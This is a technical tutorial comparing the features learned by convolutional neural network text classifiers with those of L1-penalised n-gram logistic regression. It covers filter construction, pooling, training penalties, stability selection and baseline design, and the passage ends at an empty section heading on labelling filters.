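# Comparing the features a CNN text classifier learns with those of a sparse n-gram logistic regression

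## The two models and what it means for their features to match

Text classification is the task of sorting documents into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or posts that censors took down and posts that they left alone. Two classifiers can predict these categories about equally well while using very different features. A logistic regression on short phrases is a readable list of phrases, each with a numerical weight. A convolutional neural network (CNN) builds its own features from the text during training, and those features are unlabeled. If they turned out to be much the same as the regression's phrases, the list could serve as a readable description of the CNN. Whether they are the same has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how "the same" is defined.

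Both models learn from documents labelled with the correct outcomes. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside each model until its predictions fit those labels. A model with many adjustable numbers can memorise quirks of the training documents, so researchers hold some documents out. Because they don't use these held-out documents for training or for choosing settings, performance on them is a fair guide to performance on new text.

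Before either model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) analyses consumer complaints in which "unhelpful" is split into four tokens (un, hel, pf, ul). An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "I love it" contains two 2-grams, "I love" and "love it", and one 3-gram.

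### Logistic regression on n-grams

Take m n-grams from the training documents, and let xⱼ record n-gram j in a given document, either as a count or as 1 for present and 0 for absent. Logistic regression gives each n-gram a weight wⱼ, adds up the weighted values together with a constant b (the bias), and turns the total into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

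P(outcome = 1) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative totals push it towards 1 or 0. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a short film review with six hand-made features, including the number of positive words (weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (weight −5.0). The total is 0.833, which gives a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. They also point out that the total, z, is the logarithm of the odds. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds each time its feature x increases by one, whatever else the document contains.

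Analysts don't have to design n-gram features by hand, but there can be millions of them, too many to read. Analysts therefore add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives many weights to exactly zero. The result is a sparse n-gram model, in which only a few n-grams have nonzero weights.

### The CNN, step by step

Many later text CNNs follow the small design in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), which improved on the best earlier results in four of seven sentence-classification tasks. The network takes word embeddings as input. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. Training on large amounts of text gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways. Kim's embeddings had 300 numbers per word and were trained on 100 billion words of Google News. The older alternative, the one-hot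 vector, has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. With one-hot vectors, "love" is no closer to "adore" than to "Tuesday".

The computation then runs as follows.

1. Replace each token with its vector.
2. Score every window. A filter is a set of learned weights f that covers a fixed number of tokens, say K. A document of U tokens has U − K + 1 windows of that width. For each window u the filter gives an activation, a = g(f · u + c), where f · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, c is the filter's own bias, and g is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for g is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.
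3. Keep the maximum. The highest activation of a filter anywhere in the document is its pooled activation h, one number per filter per document.
4. Multiply each pooled activation by an output weight v and add up: z = b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ, for m filters.
5. Apply the sigmoid: P(outcome = 1) = σ(z).

Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each width, so every sentence, whatever its length, became 300 numbers. Details vary between papers. For example, Ayers and colleagues use the sigmoid for g as well, and some authors apply the ReLU after the maximum instead of before it, which gives the same number.

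Steps 4 and 5 are a logistic regression, and replacing h with x and v with w gives the n-gram formula. The online lecture *Text Classification* says that the only difference is where the features come from, and the University of Edinburgh lecture slides *Neural models and word embeddings* leave students with the question of how filters differ from a logistic regression on n-grams. The regression's features exist before training, which only sets their weights, whereas the CNN learns its filters and output weights together. A pooled activation is thus a latent feature, a quantity that the model learns and nobody named in advance. Since both models share the last step, comparing them means comparing the x's with the h's.

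### A filter that is exactly an n-gram

A pooled activation can be the same as an n-gram feature. Constructing one that is relies on the fact that a window's score is the sum of separate word scores, one for each slot in the filter, plus the bias. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) use this fact to decompose filters in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*.

Take a phrase of n words, a filter n words wide, and one-hot vectors as input. In each slot, put weight 1 on the position that stands for the word the phrase has there, and 0 on all other positions. The slot now scores 1 for the right word and 0 for any other. Set the bias to −(n − 1). If r of the n words in a window are right, then

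score = r − (n − 1)

A complete match has r = n and scores 1. With even one word wrong, r is at most n − 1 and the score is 0 or less. The ReLU turns anything below 0 into 0, and the maximum over windows does the rest:

h = 1 if the phrase occurs anywhere in the document, and h = 0 otherwise

The bias for "not worth it" is −2. The phrase scores 3 − 2 = 1, while "not worth buying" scores 2 − 2 = 0.

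That is the feature xⱼ in its present-or-absent form. If the CNN has one such filter for every n-gram in the regression, and its output weights are the regression's weights, it computes the same function as the regression on every document. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, uses a version of this construction with a different non-linear function, the hyperbolic tangent, to prove that a CNN can recognise any formal language defined by a list of permitted n-grams. With the hyperbolic tangent, the match is exact only in the limit as the weights grow, because the function approaches 1 without reaching it. The same is true of the sigmoid, which also needs a slightly lower bias, −(n − ½), because a window that matches all but one word would otherwise score 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is ½.

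The two feature sets can match perfectly, but training does not guarantee it. Jacovi and colleagues found that a single trained filter often responds to several unrelated families of n-grams.

### What a filter adds and what pooling loses

The bias sets how strict the hand-built detector is. If the bias is raised by 1, a complete match scores 2, and a window with one wrong word scores 1 instead of 0. The filter then responds to partial matches, which a weight on a 3-gram cannot do because it has an effect only when the document contains exactly that 3-gram.

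In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Johnson and Zhang (2015) trained a CNN directly on one-hot vectors, without word embeddings, to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews of electronics. It used windows of three words and a vocabulary of 30,000. Heavily weighted filters activated strongly on "am entirely satisfied", "best concept ever" and "is abysmally bad", phrases that appeared in the test reviews but not in the training reviews. The filters had learned patterns such as "am … satisfied" with some adverb in the gap. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier with one weight per n-gram, on n-grams of one to three words. Of its 100 heaviest features, 28 were 2-grams and only four were 3-grams; the rest were single words like "poor" and "useless". Long n-grams are mostly too rare for such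 a model to learn much from them.

The CNN's extra reach did not always make it more accurate. On the electronics reviews, the CNN with one convolution layer had an error rate of 7.64%, compared with 8.11% for the best n-gram model, a logistic regression on reweighted n-grams. On IMDB film reviews, that regression had the lower error rate, at 8.13% compared with the CNN's 8.39%.

One-hot input lets a filter generalise across phrases that share words, and dense embeddings also let it generalise across words with similar vectors. If "adore" has nearly the same vector as "love", a filter that scores "I love" highly will score "I adore" highly too. This holds even if "adore" never occurs in the labelled documents, because its vector came from a different and much larger body of text. An n-gram regression has no weight for a word that does not appear in its training data.

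Words used in similar ways can still have opposite meanings. In the embeddings that Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same places in a sentence. After further training on film-review sentences, the nearest neighbour was "terrible". A filter on unadjusted embeddings may therefore respond similarly to phrases that push the outcome in opposite directions. Ayers and colleagues take their embeddings from BERT, a language model that gives each token a vector depending on the text around it. A filter five tokens wide can then react to something outside those five tokens, which no n-gram feature can do.

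Despite these gains, max pooling also loses information. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) noted in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* that it cannot distinguish one occurrence of a feature from several and discards the order in which features occur. Merrill proved the first point by showing that the network cannot accept only those strings of a's and b's that contain exactly one b. If a string has two b's too far apart to share a window, changing one to an a leaves the same set of distinct windows. Every maximum is therefore unchanged, and the network must give both strings the same answer. A logistic regression on counts could not single out "exactly one" either, because its total rises or falls steadily with the count, but it would give the two strings different scores.

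Other pooling methods partly recover the information that max pooling discards. Kalchbrenner and colleagues keep the k highest activations of each filter instead of one. In an example from *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), max pooling reduces three filters to 9, 8 and 5, whereas pooling with k = 2 keeps 9 and 7 for the first, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3 and 5 for the third. Johnson and Zhang got their best single-layer result on news topics by averaging activations over ten sections of each article. A single maximum worked better for sentiment, where one strong phrase can determine the label.

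### One sentence through both models

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the n-gram model counts 2-grams and has weights of +1.5 for "I love", +0.5 for "love it", −1.5 for "I hate" and −0.5 for "hate it", with a bias of 0. The sentence "I love it" contains the first two, so z = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, and the predicted probability that the sentence is positive is σ(2.0) = 0.88.

For the CNN, suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the first for how favourable the word is and the second for how much it resembles "I". (In real embeddings the numbers have no such clear meanings.) Then "I" is (0, 1), "we" is (0, 0.9), "love" is (1, 0), "adore" is (0.9, 0), "hate" is (−1, 0) and "it" is (0, 0.2). Filter A is two words wide, with weights (0, 1) in its first slot, weights (1, 0) in its second, and a bias of −1. It scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on the window "I love" and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 on "love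 it", which the ReLU turns into 0, so its pooled activation is 1. Filter B is the same except that its second slot has weights (−1, 0), and its pooled activation on this sentence is 0. With output weights of +2 for filter A and −2 for filter B, and a bias of 0, the total is z = 2.0 and the probability is again 0.88.

| Text | n-gram model: z | Probability | Filter A | Filter B | CNN: z | Probability |
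|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love it | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| I hate it | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| we adore it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| I love it I love it | 4.0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The models agree perfectly on the first two texts. The regression has no weighted n-grams in "we adore it", so it predicts a probability of 0.5, while the CNN is fairly confident. Repetition changes the regression's prediction but not the CNN's. The regression would also have stayed at 0.88 if it had recorded whether each n-gram was present instead of counting occurrences.

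### Three senses of "match"

Early work on text CNNs examined filters mainly to explain why the networks did well. Social scientists wanted to use the filters to find texts worth testing in experiments. An experimenter who wants to know how a text affects its readers usually writes a few versions beforehand and assigns them at random, but those versions may make no difference. Ayers and colleagues use a CNN to find better candidates by looking for phrases that predict whether a post gets censored or a complaint gets a timely answer. That only works if a person can tell what the filters respond to. As one baseline, Ayers and colleagues trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on 3-grams. They compared the two models on the phrases each one found, the correlation between their features, and how well each set of features predicted the outcome. These comparisons correspond roughly to three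 meanings of "match", and filter A and the 2-gram "I love" show how much those meanings can differ.

In the simplest sense, features match when both models pick out the same phrases. A filter's top phrases are the windows of text that activate it most strongly. A person reads them and gives the filter a short description, called the filter label. The regression's phrases are the n-grams that kept a nonzero weight. The toy pair matches completely by this test, because "I love" is both the window that activates filter A most and the n-gram with the largest positive weight in the regression.

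A match can also mean that the two features' values rise and fall together across documents. The usual measure is correlation, and a table of correlations between every CNN feature and every feature of the other model is called a feature correlation matrix. Across the four texts above, filter A has a correlation of 0.66 with the count of "I love" and 0.73 with its presence. Four texts are far too few to draw conclusions from, but the synonym and the repetition that lower these correlations would also do so in real data. Two features can also correlate strongly without responding to the same phrases. If a politician's name and title nearly always appear in the same posts, a filter for the name will correlate strongly with an n-gram for the title.

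In the most demanding sense, two features match if they have the same effect on the prediction. Setting filter A to zero for "I love it" lowers the CNN's probability from 0.88 to 0.50. Removing "I love" from the regression lowers its probability only from 0.88 to 0.62, because "love it" still contributes. Both models gave the sentence 0.88 by adding up different contributions, so similar accuracy doesn't show that their features match in this sense.

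This last sense bears most directly on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes rather than just sounding plausible. The regression's weights are a faithful explanation of the regression because they define what it computes. A filter's label is a guess based on the few windows that somebody read, and so is an n-gram proposed as a substitute for the filter. Shared phrases make such a guess reasonable, and a high correlation makes it more so, but neither tests whether changing the text or the network changes the prediction as the guess implies.

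## Training the CNN and the sparse n-gram model for a fair comparison

Poor training can exaggerate the differences between two models. A phrase missing from the regression's vocabulary cannot appear in its list of features, and a CNN with sixteen near-copies of one filter has only one feature to match with the regression's. Both models therefore need the right settings before anyone compares their features. Ayers and colleagues' two models are a good example because they report nearly all the settings and designed the CNN so that people could read its filters.

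### Window widths, filters and embeddings

Window width sets the longest phrase that a filter can match. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners’ Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, took Kim's one-layer design and changed one setting at a time on nine sets of sentences. On film-review sentences, accuracy with a single width rose from 77.85% for one-word windows to 80.48% for three words, 81.13% for five and 81.65% for seven, then fell to 80.91% for thirty. They advise searching between one and ten words for the best width and adding only widths close to it. Because accuracy changes little near the peak, a researcher who wants short, readable phrases loses little accuracy by choosing a narrower window.

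The number of filters is a harder compromise. Zhang and Wallace suggest 100 to 600 per width, far more than anyone could carefully read and label. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021), Zhao, Singh and colleagues trained a CNN with windows of one, two and three words on 20,000 Yelp reviews and varied the number of filters per width from 3 to 50. Accuracy rose most between 3 and 10 filters, less between 10 and 20, and then flattened out. They also found that different filters partly extracted the same n-grams, so 50 filters per width gave fewer than 50 distinct features. Ayers and colleagues used 16 filters in all, which is few enough to read but probably too few for the best accuracy a CNN could reach on their data.

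The word vectors can be static, tuned or contextual. Static embeddings give a word the same vector everywhere, and training does not change them. Tuned embeddings start out static, but training adjusts them along with the filters. Contextual embeddings, such as BERT's, vary with the surrounding text. Zhang and Wallace got better accuracy from tuned than from static vectors on every dataset. They got poor results from one-hot vectors, which they attributed to the short sentences. Ayers and colleagues used two small BERT models without training them further. They advise anyone who does train them further to set the test documents aside first, because the embeddings would otherwise be trained on them.

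### What a five-token window contains

With static embeddings, the five tokens in a window determine its five vectors. A filter therefore has the same activation on "a pay day loan from" in every document that contains it.

Each layer of BERT, by contrast, mixes information from the surrounding tokens, potentially all of them, into a token's vector. By the last layer, the vector for "loan" can contain information about a lawsuit mentioned three sentences later. The same five tokens can then produce a high activation in one complaint and a low one in another. The phrase shows only part of what the filter's calculation used, and an n-gram can match only the part of the activation that depends on the phrase. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody can confirm that the context a human reader supplies is the same context that the vectors encode.

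BERT also puts a marker at the start of each text, which counts as a token. Some of the top phrases in both of their models include this marker, so a filter can respond to a phrase specifically when it is at the start of a document, which an ordinary n-gram can't express.

Two checks would show how much contextual embeddings affect the comparison in a given model. The first is to collect every occurrence of an identical window and measure how much its activations vary. With static embeddings, they would not vary at all. The second is to train another CNN on static vectors. If its accuracy stays about the same and its features match the regression's much better, context explains a good part of the original mismatch.

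### The training loss, term by term

Training minimises a loss, a single number that is larger when the model does worse. For a CNN with one window width, Ayers and colleagues use

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ₁ Σ f² + λ₂ max R + λ₃ Σ |v|

N is the number of documents, yᵢ is the outcome of document i (1 or 0), and pᵢ is the CNN's predicted probability of outcome 1. The sums in the second and fourth terms run over all filter weights f and all output weights v. The three λ's set the strength of the penalties.

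The first term is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the outcomes. A censored post adds 0.11 to the sum if the CNN gave censorship a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The second term, an L2 penalty, keeps the filter weights small without setting many of them to zero. The fourth term, an L1 penalty on the output weights, pushes those of unhelpful filters to zero or near it.

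The unusual third term penalizes only the largest entry of R, a table with one row and one column per filter. Each entry is the correlation between two filters' activations across every window of every document, with negative correlations and the diagonal set to 0. At any moment, the penalty therefore applies only to the most similar pair of filters. It is meant to make the filters learn distinct features instead of repeating the same one. Ayers and colleagues illustrate the effect with grids of filter correlations at penalties of 0, 10 and 50.

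This penalty does not prevent all duplicates. When there are several window widths, the second and third terms are computed separately for each width, so a five-token filter can copy a seven-token filter without being penalized. The correlation is also computed across windows, but the model predicts from pooled activations, one per document. Two filters that respond to the same long phrase but peak two tokens apart may have a low correlation across windows even though their maxima rise and fall together. The finished Weibo model seems to contain such a pair. One five-character filter responds most strongly to 武汉病毒所 (Wuhan Institute of Virology). The top phrases of another all begin two characters later, with 病毒所, as in 病毒所党委 (the institute's party committee).

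| Setting | Weibo posts | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token vector | 288 | 128 |
| Tokens per text | 150 | 250 |
| Window widths | 5 and 7 | 5 |
| Filters | 8 per width | 16 |
| λ₁, on squared filter weights | 0.001 | 0 |
| λ₂, on filter correlation | 3 | 0.5 |
| λ₃, on absolute output weights | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Trainable numbers | 27,681 | 10,273 |

Ayers and colleagues chose these settings by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training documents into five parts, trained the model on four and scored it on the fifth, rotating which part was held out. They tried 486 combinations of settings for the posts and 1,440 for the complaints. The combination they selected for the complaints model had no L2 penalty.

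### Discarding filters and choosing a model

Some trained filters give almost the same pooled activation to every document, so they act like an addition to the bias. Ayers and colleagues dropped any filter whose pooled activations spanned less than 0.05 from lowest to highest, which removed 4 of the 16 filters in each model. Their filters use a sigmoid, so all activations lie between 0 and 1, and 0.05 is a twentieth of the possible range.

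The rule has little effect on these models' predictions. Among the discarded Weibo filters, the largest output weight in absolute value is −0.80, so that filter can move the total z by less than 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 between any two posts, which changes the odds of censorship by about 4%. The same cut-off would make no sense for a filter with a ReLU, whose activations have no upper limit. Multiplying the range by the absolute value of the output weight gives a measure that works for both kinds of filter. With or without this weighting, the range depends on the two most extreme documents, so a filter that responds to a single post can pass.

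Ayers and colleagues then chose among models by accuracy, redundancy (how strongly the filters correlate with one another) and the number of useful filters left after applying the 0.05 rule. They call this more subjective than taking the most accurate model. The approach is reasonable because they wanted features that people could read, but it means their results apply to CNNs that someone selected for readability.

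The penalties limit the conclusions in the same way. Suppose a bank already sorts complaints with a 300-filter CNN and wants to know whether a list of phrases describes it. Retraining with a correlation penalty would produce a different network, and a good match between the phrases and that network would not be evidence about the one in use. The audit therefore has to use the existing weights. The auditor can deal with redundancy afterwards by grouping filters whose pooled activations correlate strongly and labeling each group once.

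Simplifying a network can make it much easier to explain without changing its accuracy, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the network still relies on the same features. Zhao and colleagues placed a small neural network after the pooling step. This network amounts to a collection of linear formulas, each applying to a different region of the inputs. An L1 penalty on the network cut the number of formulas from 621 to 25, and a stronger penalty cut it to six, while test accuracy stayed at about 90.7%.

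### Why an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

The sparse n-gram model minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight of n-gram j and the penalty usually leaves out the bias. (Some software asks for C, the reciprocal of λ, so that a small C means a strong penalty.)

Suppose an n-gram is recorded as present or absent and its weight is zero. Let g be the number of documents that contain it and have outcome 1, minus the expected number under the current model. Moving the weight a small distance ε from zero, in the better direction, lowers the first term by about |g|ε and raises the penalty by λε. The move reduces the total only if |g| is greater than λ, and otherwise the weight stays at exactly zero. A squared penalty would rise by only λε², which is tiny compared with |g|ε when ε is small. Some movement would then nearly always reduce the total, which is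 why L2 penalties shrink weights without eliminating them.

The test favours common phrases. In a balanced collection of 10,000 documents, a model with only a bias predicts 0.5 for every document. A phrase that occurs in 8 documents, all with outcome 1, then has g = 8 − 4 = 4. A phrase that occurs in 1,000 documents, 520 of them with outcome 1, has g = 520 − 500 = 20. If λ is 10, only the second phrase gets a weight, although the first predicts the outcome perfectly where it occurs.

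Rescaling can reverse this order. If the analyst divides each column of the data by its standard deviation, the two values become about 141 and 67, and the rare phrase enters the model first. Either choice is valid, but it can determine whether the regression lists rare phrases, which a CNN filter may well respond to.

### Which n-grams the regression may use

The first setting to choose is the n-gram length. Most of the features with the largest weights in Johnson and Zhang's n-gram model were single words, but an analyst doesn't have to fix one length in advance. *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan* (2026) tuned the range on validation data (documents kept back for choosing settings). Its best logistic regression used 1- to 3-grams for one task and 1- to 2-grams for another.

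Many analysts also delete stop words, very common words such as "the", "of" and "and". Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, tested this on about 7,000 US Supreme Court opinions for each of two tasks, predicting whether a decision was liberal or conservative and whether it rested on constitutional law. He tried three standard lists, each with n-grams of up to two and up to three words. Deleting stop words lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses, by between 0.001 and 0.017 in all twelve tests, but none of the differences was statistically significant. He then deleted each of roughly 18,500 words in turn and built a custom list from the deletions that helped. On held-out opinions, that list raised F1 by 0.0023 on one task and 0.0001 on the other, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

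Deleting stop words is a problem for a comparison of features mainly because it creates n-grams that aren't in the text. Software normally deletes stop words before it forms n-grams, so words that were apart become neighbours. "Secretary of the Treasury" yields the 2-gram "Secretary Treasury", which no CNN window contains. Deletion can also make different phrases identical, such as the Constitution's Privileges *and* Immunities Clause and its Privileges *or* Immunities Clause, an example Dickinson points out. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which classifies descriptions of software vulnerabilities, keeps stop words in its baseline because "not" and "without" can change the meaning.

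A frequency cut-off saves memory by removing rare n-grams. For present-or-absent features without rescaling, |g| is always smaller than the number of documents containing the n-gram, so an n-gram found in λ documents or fewer could never receive a weight, and removing it has no other effect. A higher cut-off also removes n-grams that might have received one. The software-vulnerability baseline only requires an n-gram to appear in two descriptions, and Dickinson requires it to appear in five opinions.

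The n-gram model can represent each n-gram by its count, its presence, or its TF-IDF score, which is the count multiplied by a factor that is larger for n-grams found in few documents. Presence is the most similar to a pooled activation, since both ignore repetition. Counts may predict better, though, and fitting a model with each takes very little extra time.

### Choosing the penalty

Researchers commonly choose λ either by cross-validation, taking the value that predicts best, or by setting a feature budget and taking the weakest penalty that leaves no more than a fixed number of n-grams. Ayers and colleagues allowed at most sixteen 3-grams, to match their sixteen filters.

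Cross-validation tends to keep too many features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrated this with data on a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, which covered 115 samples and the activity levels of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, turning the shuffled genes into pure noise. When they fitted a lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty), the cross-validated model included 14 of the shuffled genes. An n-gram model has the same problem, so a researcher who assumes that every phrase it selects matters will be explaining some that were selected by chance.

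Limiting both models to the same number of features, such as sixteen filters and sixteen 3-grams, favors the CNN, because one filter can respond to a whole family of phrases while a 3-gram matches a single string. Reporting both a budgeted and a cross-validated regression avoids having to decide which is fairer. The budgeted version shows how well a short list of n-grams performs, and the cross-validated version shows how much of the CNN's advantage disappears when the list can grow.

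### Two n-grams that always occur together

Suppose that in some collection of complaints "pay day" and "day loan" only ever occur inside "pay day loan". Their columns in the data are then identical, a case of perfect collinearity. The prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 1.2, there are many ways to reach it:

| Weight on "pay day" | Weight on "day loan" | Sum | L1 penalty (÷ λ) | Squared penalty (÷ λ) |
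|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.64 |

The first three rows have the same fit and L1 penalty, so the objective is the same for all three, and which n-gram ends up on the list depends on the software. A squared penalty would be lowest for the even split.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) covers the general case, including logistic regression. There is either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions make the same predictions and have the same total of absolute weights, and no two give the same variable opposite signs, which rules out cases like the last row. But the sets of variables with nonzero weights can differ. In an example with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms kept different sets at the same λ, one with four variables and one with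 three. The solution is unique with probability one when the data are continuous measurements, but that guarantee doesn't cover n-gram counts, which are whole numbers.

Text often produces such duplicates. Any stock phrase of five words contains three overlapping 3-grams, and if the phrase never varies, their columns are identical. Ayers and colleagues had to drop several of their selected Weibo 3-grams for this reason. Even without exact duplicates, overlapping single words and 2-grams depend strongly on each other by construction, as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) notes.

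Near-duplicate n-grams usually leave a unique solution, but a small change in the documents can replace one n-gram with another. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso. They assumed that two variables are equally good stand-ins for an important unobserved variable. With high probability, the lasso selects one of the two, with either equally likely, and then selects an unrelated variable before the other. If a CNN filter matches the n-gram left out, a simple comparison of the two models' feature lists would make it look as if the regression had missed something.

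### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is to repeat the selection many times and keep only what recurs:

1. Draw a random half of the training documents.
2. Fit the L1-penalised model and note which n-grams have nonzero weights.
3. Repeat, for example 100 times.
4. Keep the n-grams selected in at least a fraction π of the runs.

Under certain assumptions there is a limit on the number of noise variables that get through. If there are p candidates, an average of q selected per run and a threshold π above ½, then

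expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 5,000 candidate n-grams, 16 selected per run and a threshold of 0.8, the limit is 256 / 3,000, or about 0.09. It assumes, among other things, that the noise variables are interchangeable, meaning each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this assumption perhaps stronger than one would wish. N-grams range from very common to very rare, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. On the shuffled gene data, at least four of the six real genes were clearly separated from the noise, and all six were when the penalties were also randomised.

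Plain stability selection has a weakness that is serious for text. If three overlapping n-grams from one phrase are equally good, each may be selected in about a third of the runs. None reaches the threshold, so the phrase is missing from the results even though some part of it was selected every time. Faletto and Bien call this vote-splitting. In their simulation, ten near-copies of the most important variable were selected less often than many variables with much weaker effects.

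Their solution is to count a run in favour of a cluster if it selects any member of that cluster. The analyst has to define the clusters beforehand, which *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) lists as a drawback. This isn't too difficult for n-grams, since overlapping n-grams that are very highly correlated in the training documents form natural groups. The analyst needs to fix the groups before looking at the CNN's filters, or the grouping could create an artificial match.

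One alternative is the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. Tibshirani notes that any amount of squared penalty makes the solution unique. The elastic net also tends to spread weight across duplicates, so the list gets longer but more dependable. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, keep the L1 penalty but give each variable its own penalty weight, based on a ranking of predictive power that accounts for correlation.

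The CNN needs repeated training as well. Zhang and Wallace ran ten-fold cross-validation 100 times with the same settings and folds, and average accuracy still varied by up to 1.5 percentage points because of random starting weights and other randomness in training. Features can presumably vary more than accuracy, since many different features can give the same accuracy. Ayers and colleagues list the stability of learned features across runs as a question for future work. It helps to train several CNNs and match their features against each other before matching them against the regression's, because if two CNN runs share only 10 of 16 features, the regression can't be expected to share 14.

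### How strong a linear baseline can be

A well-built n-gram model can come close to a CNN's accuracy on some tasks. Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, compared a one-layer CNN with the best published linear results on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million training documents. The CNN had the lower error rate on all eight. The gap was under one percentage point on two news datasets and one dataset of encyclopaedia entries (1.12% against 1.31% on the encyclopaedia entries), but about seven points on Amazon star ratings (37.51% against 44.74%). CNNs also do better on short texts. On Zhang and Wallace's nine sentence datasets, a CNN beat a linear model trained on single words and 2-grams by between 1 and 9 points.

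Recent comparisons mostly set linear models against transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression on TF-IDF features scored 89.9% across 1,008 items from six tasks, and a fine-tuned encoder called Laya scored 84.2%. The regression was trained separately for each task. It took 1.2 milliseconds per item, compared with Laya's 132. In *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-catalogue tasks, TF-IDF came first at identifying register and third at assigning one of 21 subjects, ahead of several much larger models. In *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a linear classifier with at most 1,000 features sorted life-science texts into four classes with an F1 of 0.97.

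Linear models don't always outperform transformers. For a Polish safety classifier, *Baszta* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.868 for n-gram logistic regression and 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. On text from a different source, these scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier study in which TF-IDF logistic regression outperformed several BERT-family models, but warns that such classifiers perform worse when training data is scarce or some classes are rare.

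These results show how well a model can perform with many n-grams. The regressions in *Sirius-Tiamat* and *Baszta* also use word fragments a few characters long. A list of 16 whole-word phrases is a much weaker model, so its accuracy doesn't show the best that readable features can achieve.

### A checklist for the baseline

Each of the following limitations in an n-gram model can make a CNN's features look more original than they are. The n-gram model in Ayers and colleagues has most of them, partly for good reasons, such as keeping its list short and its phrases comparable in length to the CNN's.

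- The regression uses one n-gram length only. Ayers and colleagues used 3-grams because BERT splits words into pieces, so that three words are roughly as long as a five-token window. But one of the top phrases in the complaints model is the single word "unhelpful" followed by a full stop, which fills all five tokens. A regression restricted to 3-grams cannot contain that feature. Lengths of one to three, or up to the width of the window, would fix this.

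- The frequency cut-off is high. Ayers and colleagues excluded 3-grams that occurred fewer than 200 times in the Weibo data and fewer than 50 times in the complaints. The complaints dataset has only 6,848 documents. Three-word strings are rare to begin with, so cut-offs like these remove many specific phrases that a filter could still respond to. A minimum of two to five documents is safer.

- The feature budget is small, and uninformative strings take up part of it. Of the 14 3-grams listed for the complaints, seven contain "xxxx", the mark that replaces personal details. Merging repeated marks into one token, or deleting them for both models, would free those places. A second regression with a cross-validated penalty would show what the budget costs.

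- The two models split the text differently. The Weibo CNN reads Chinese characters, at most seven at a time, while the regression's 3-grams are made of words. One of them, "Hubei Provincial Party Committee, Secretary, Jiang Chaoliang", takes about nine characters and doesn't fit in any of the CNN's windows. Running the regression on the CNN's own tokens, at least as a second version, separates differences in features from differences in tokenisation.

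- Only one model loses its stop words. In the complaints study, the CNN has filters labelled "infinitive verb" and "use of contractions", and Ayers and colleagues observe that only their model learned grammatical features. The regression had little chance to. Its list includes "attempting collect debt", so the word "to" had already gone.

- The models see different amounts of text or different class weights. If the CNN reads only the first 250 tokens of a complaint, the regression should read the same 250. Ayers and colleagues also weighted the CNN's loss to make up for the smaller number of late responses, and a regression trained for comparison needs the same weights.

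## Labelling a filter from the phrases that activate it most

A filter in Ayers and colleagues' complaints model is a list of 640 weights, 128 for each of the five tokens in its window. A reader can't interpret those weights directly, whereas an n-gram is already in words, so comparing the CNN with the regression depends on the filter labels. A wrong label can make matching features look different or different features look the same.

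### A procedure for writing labels

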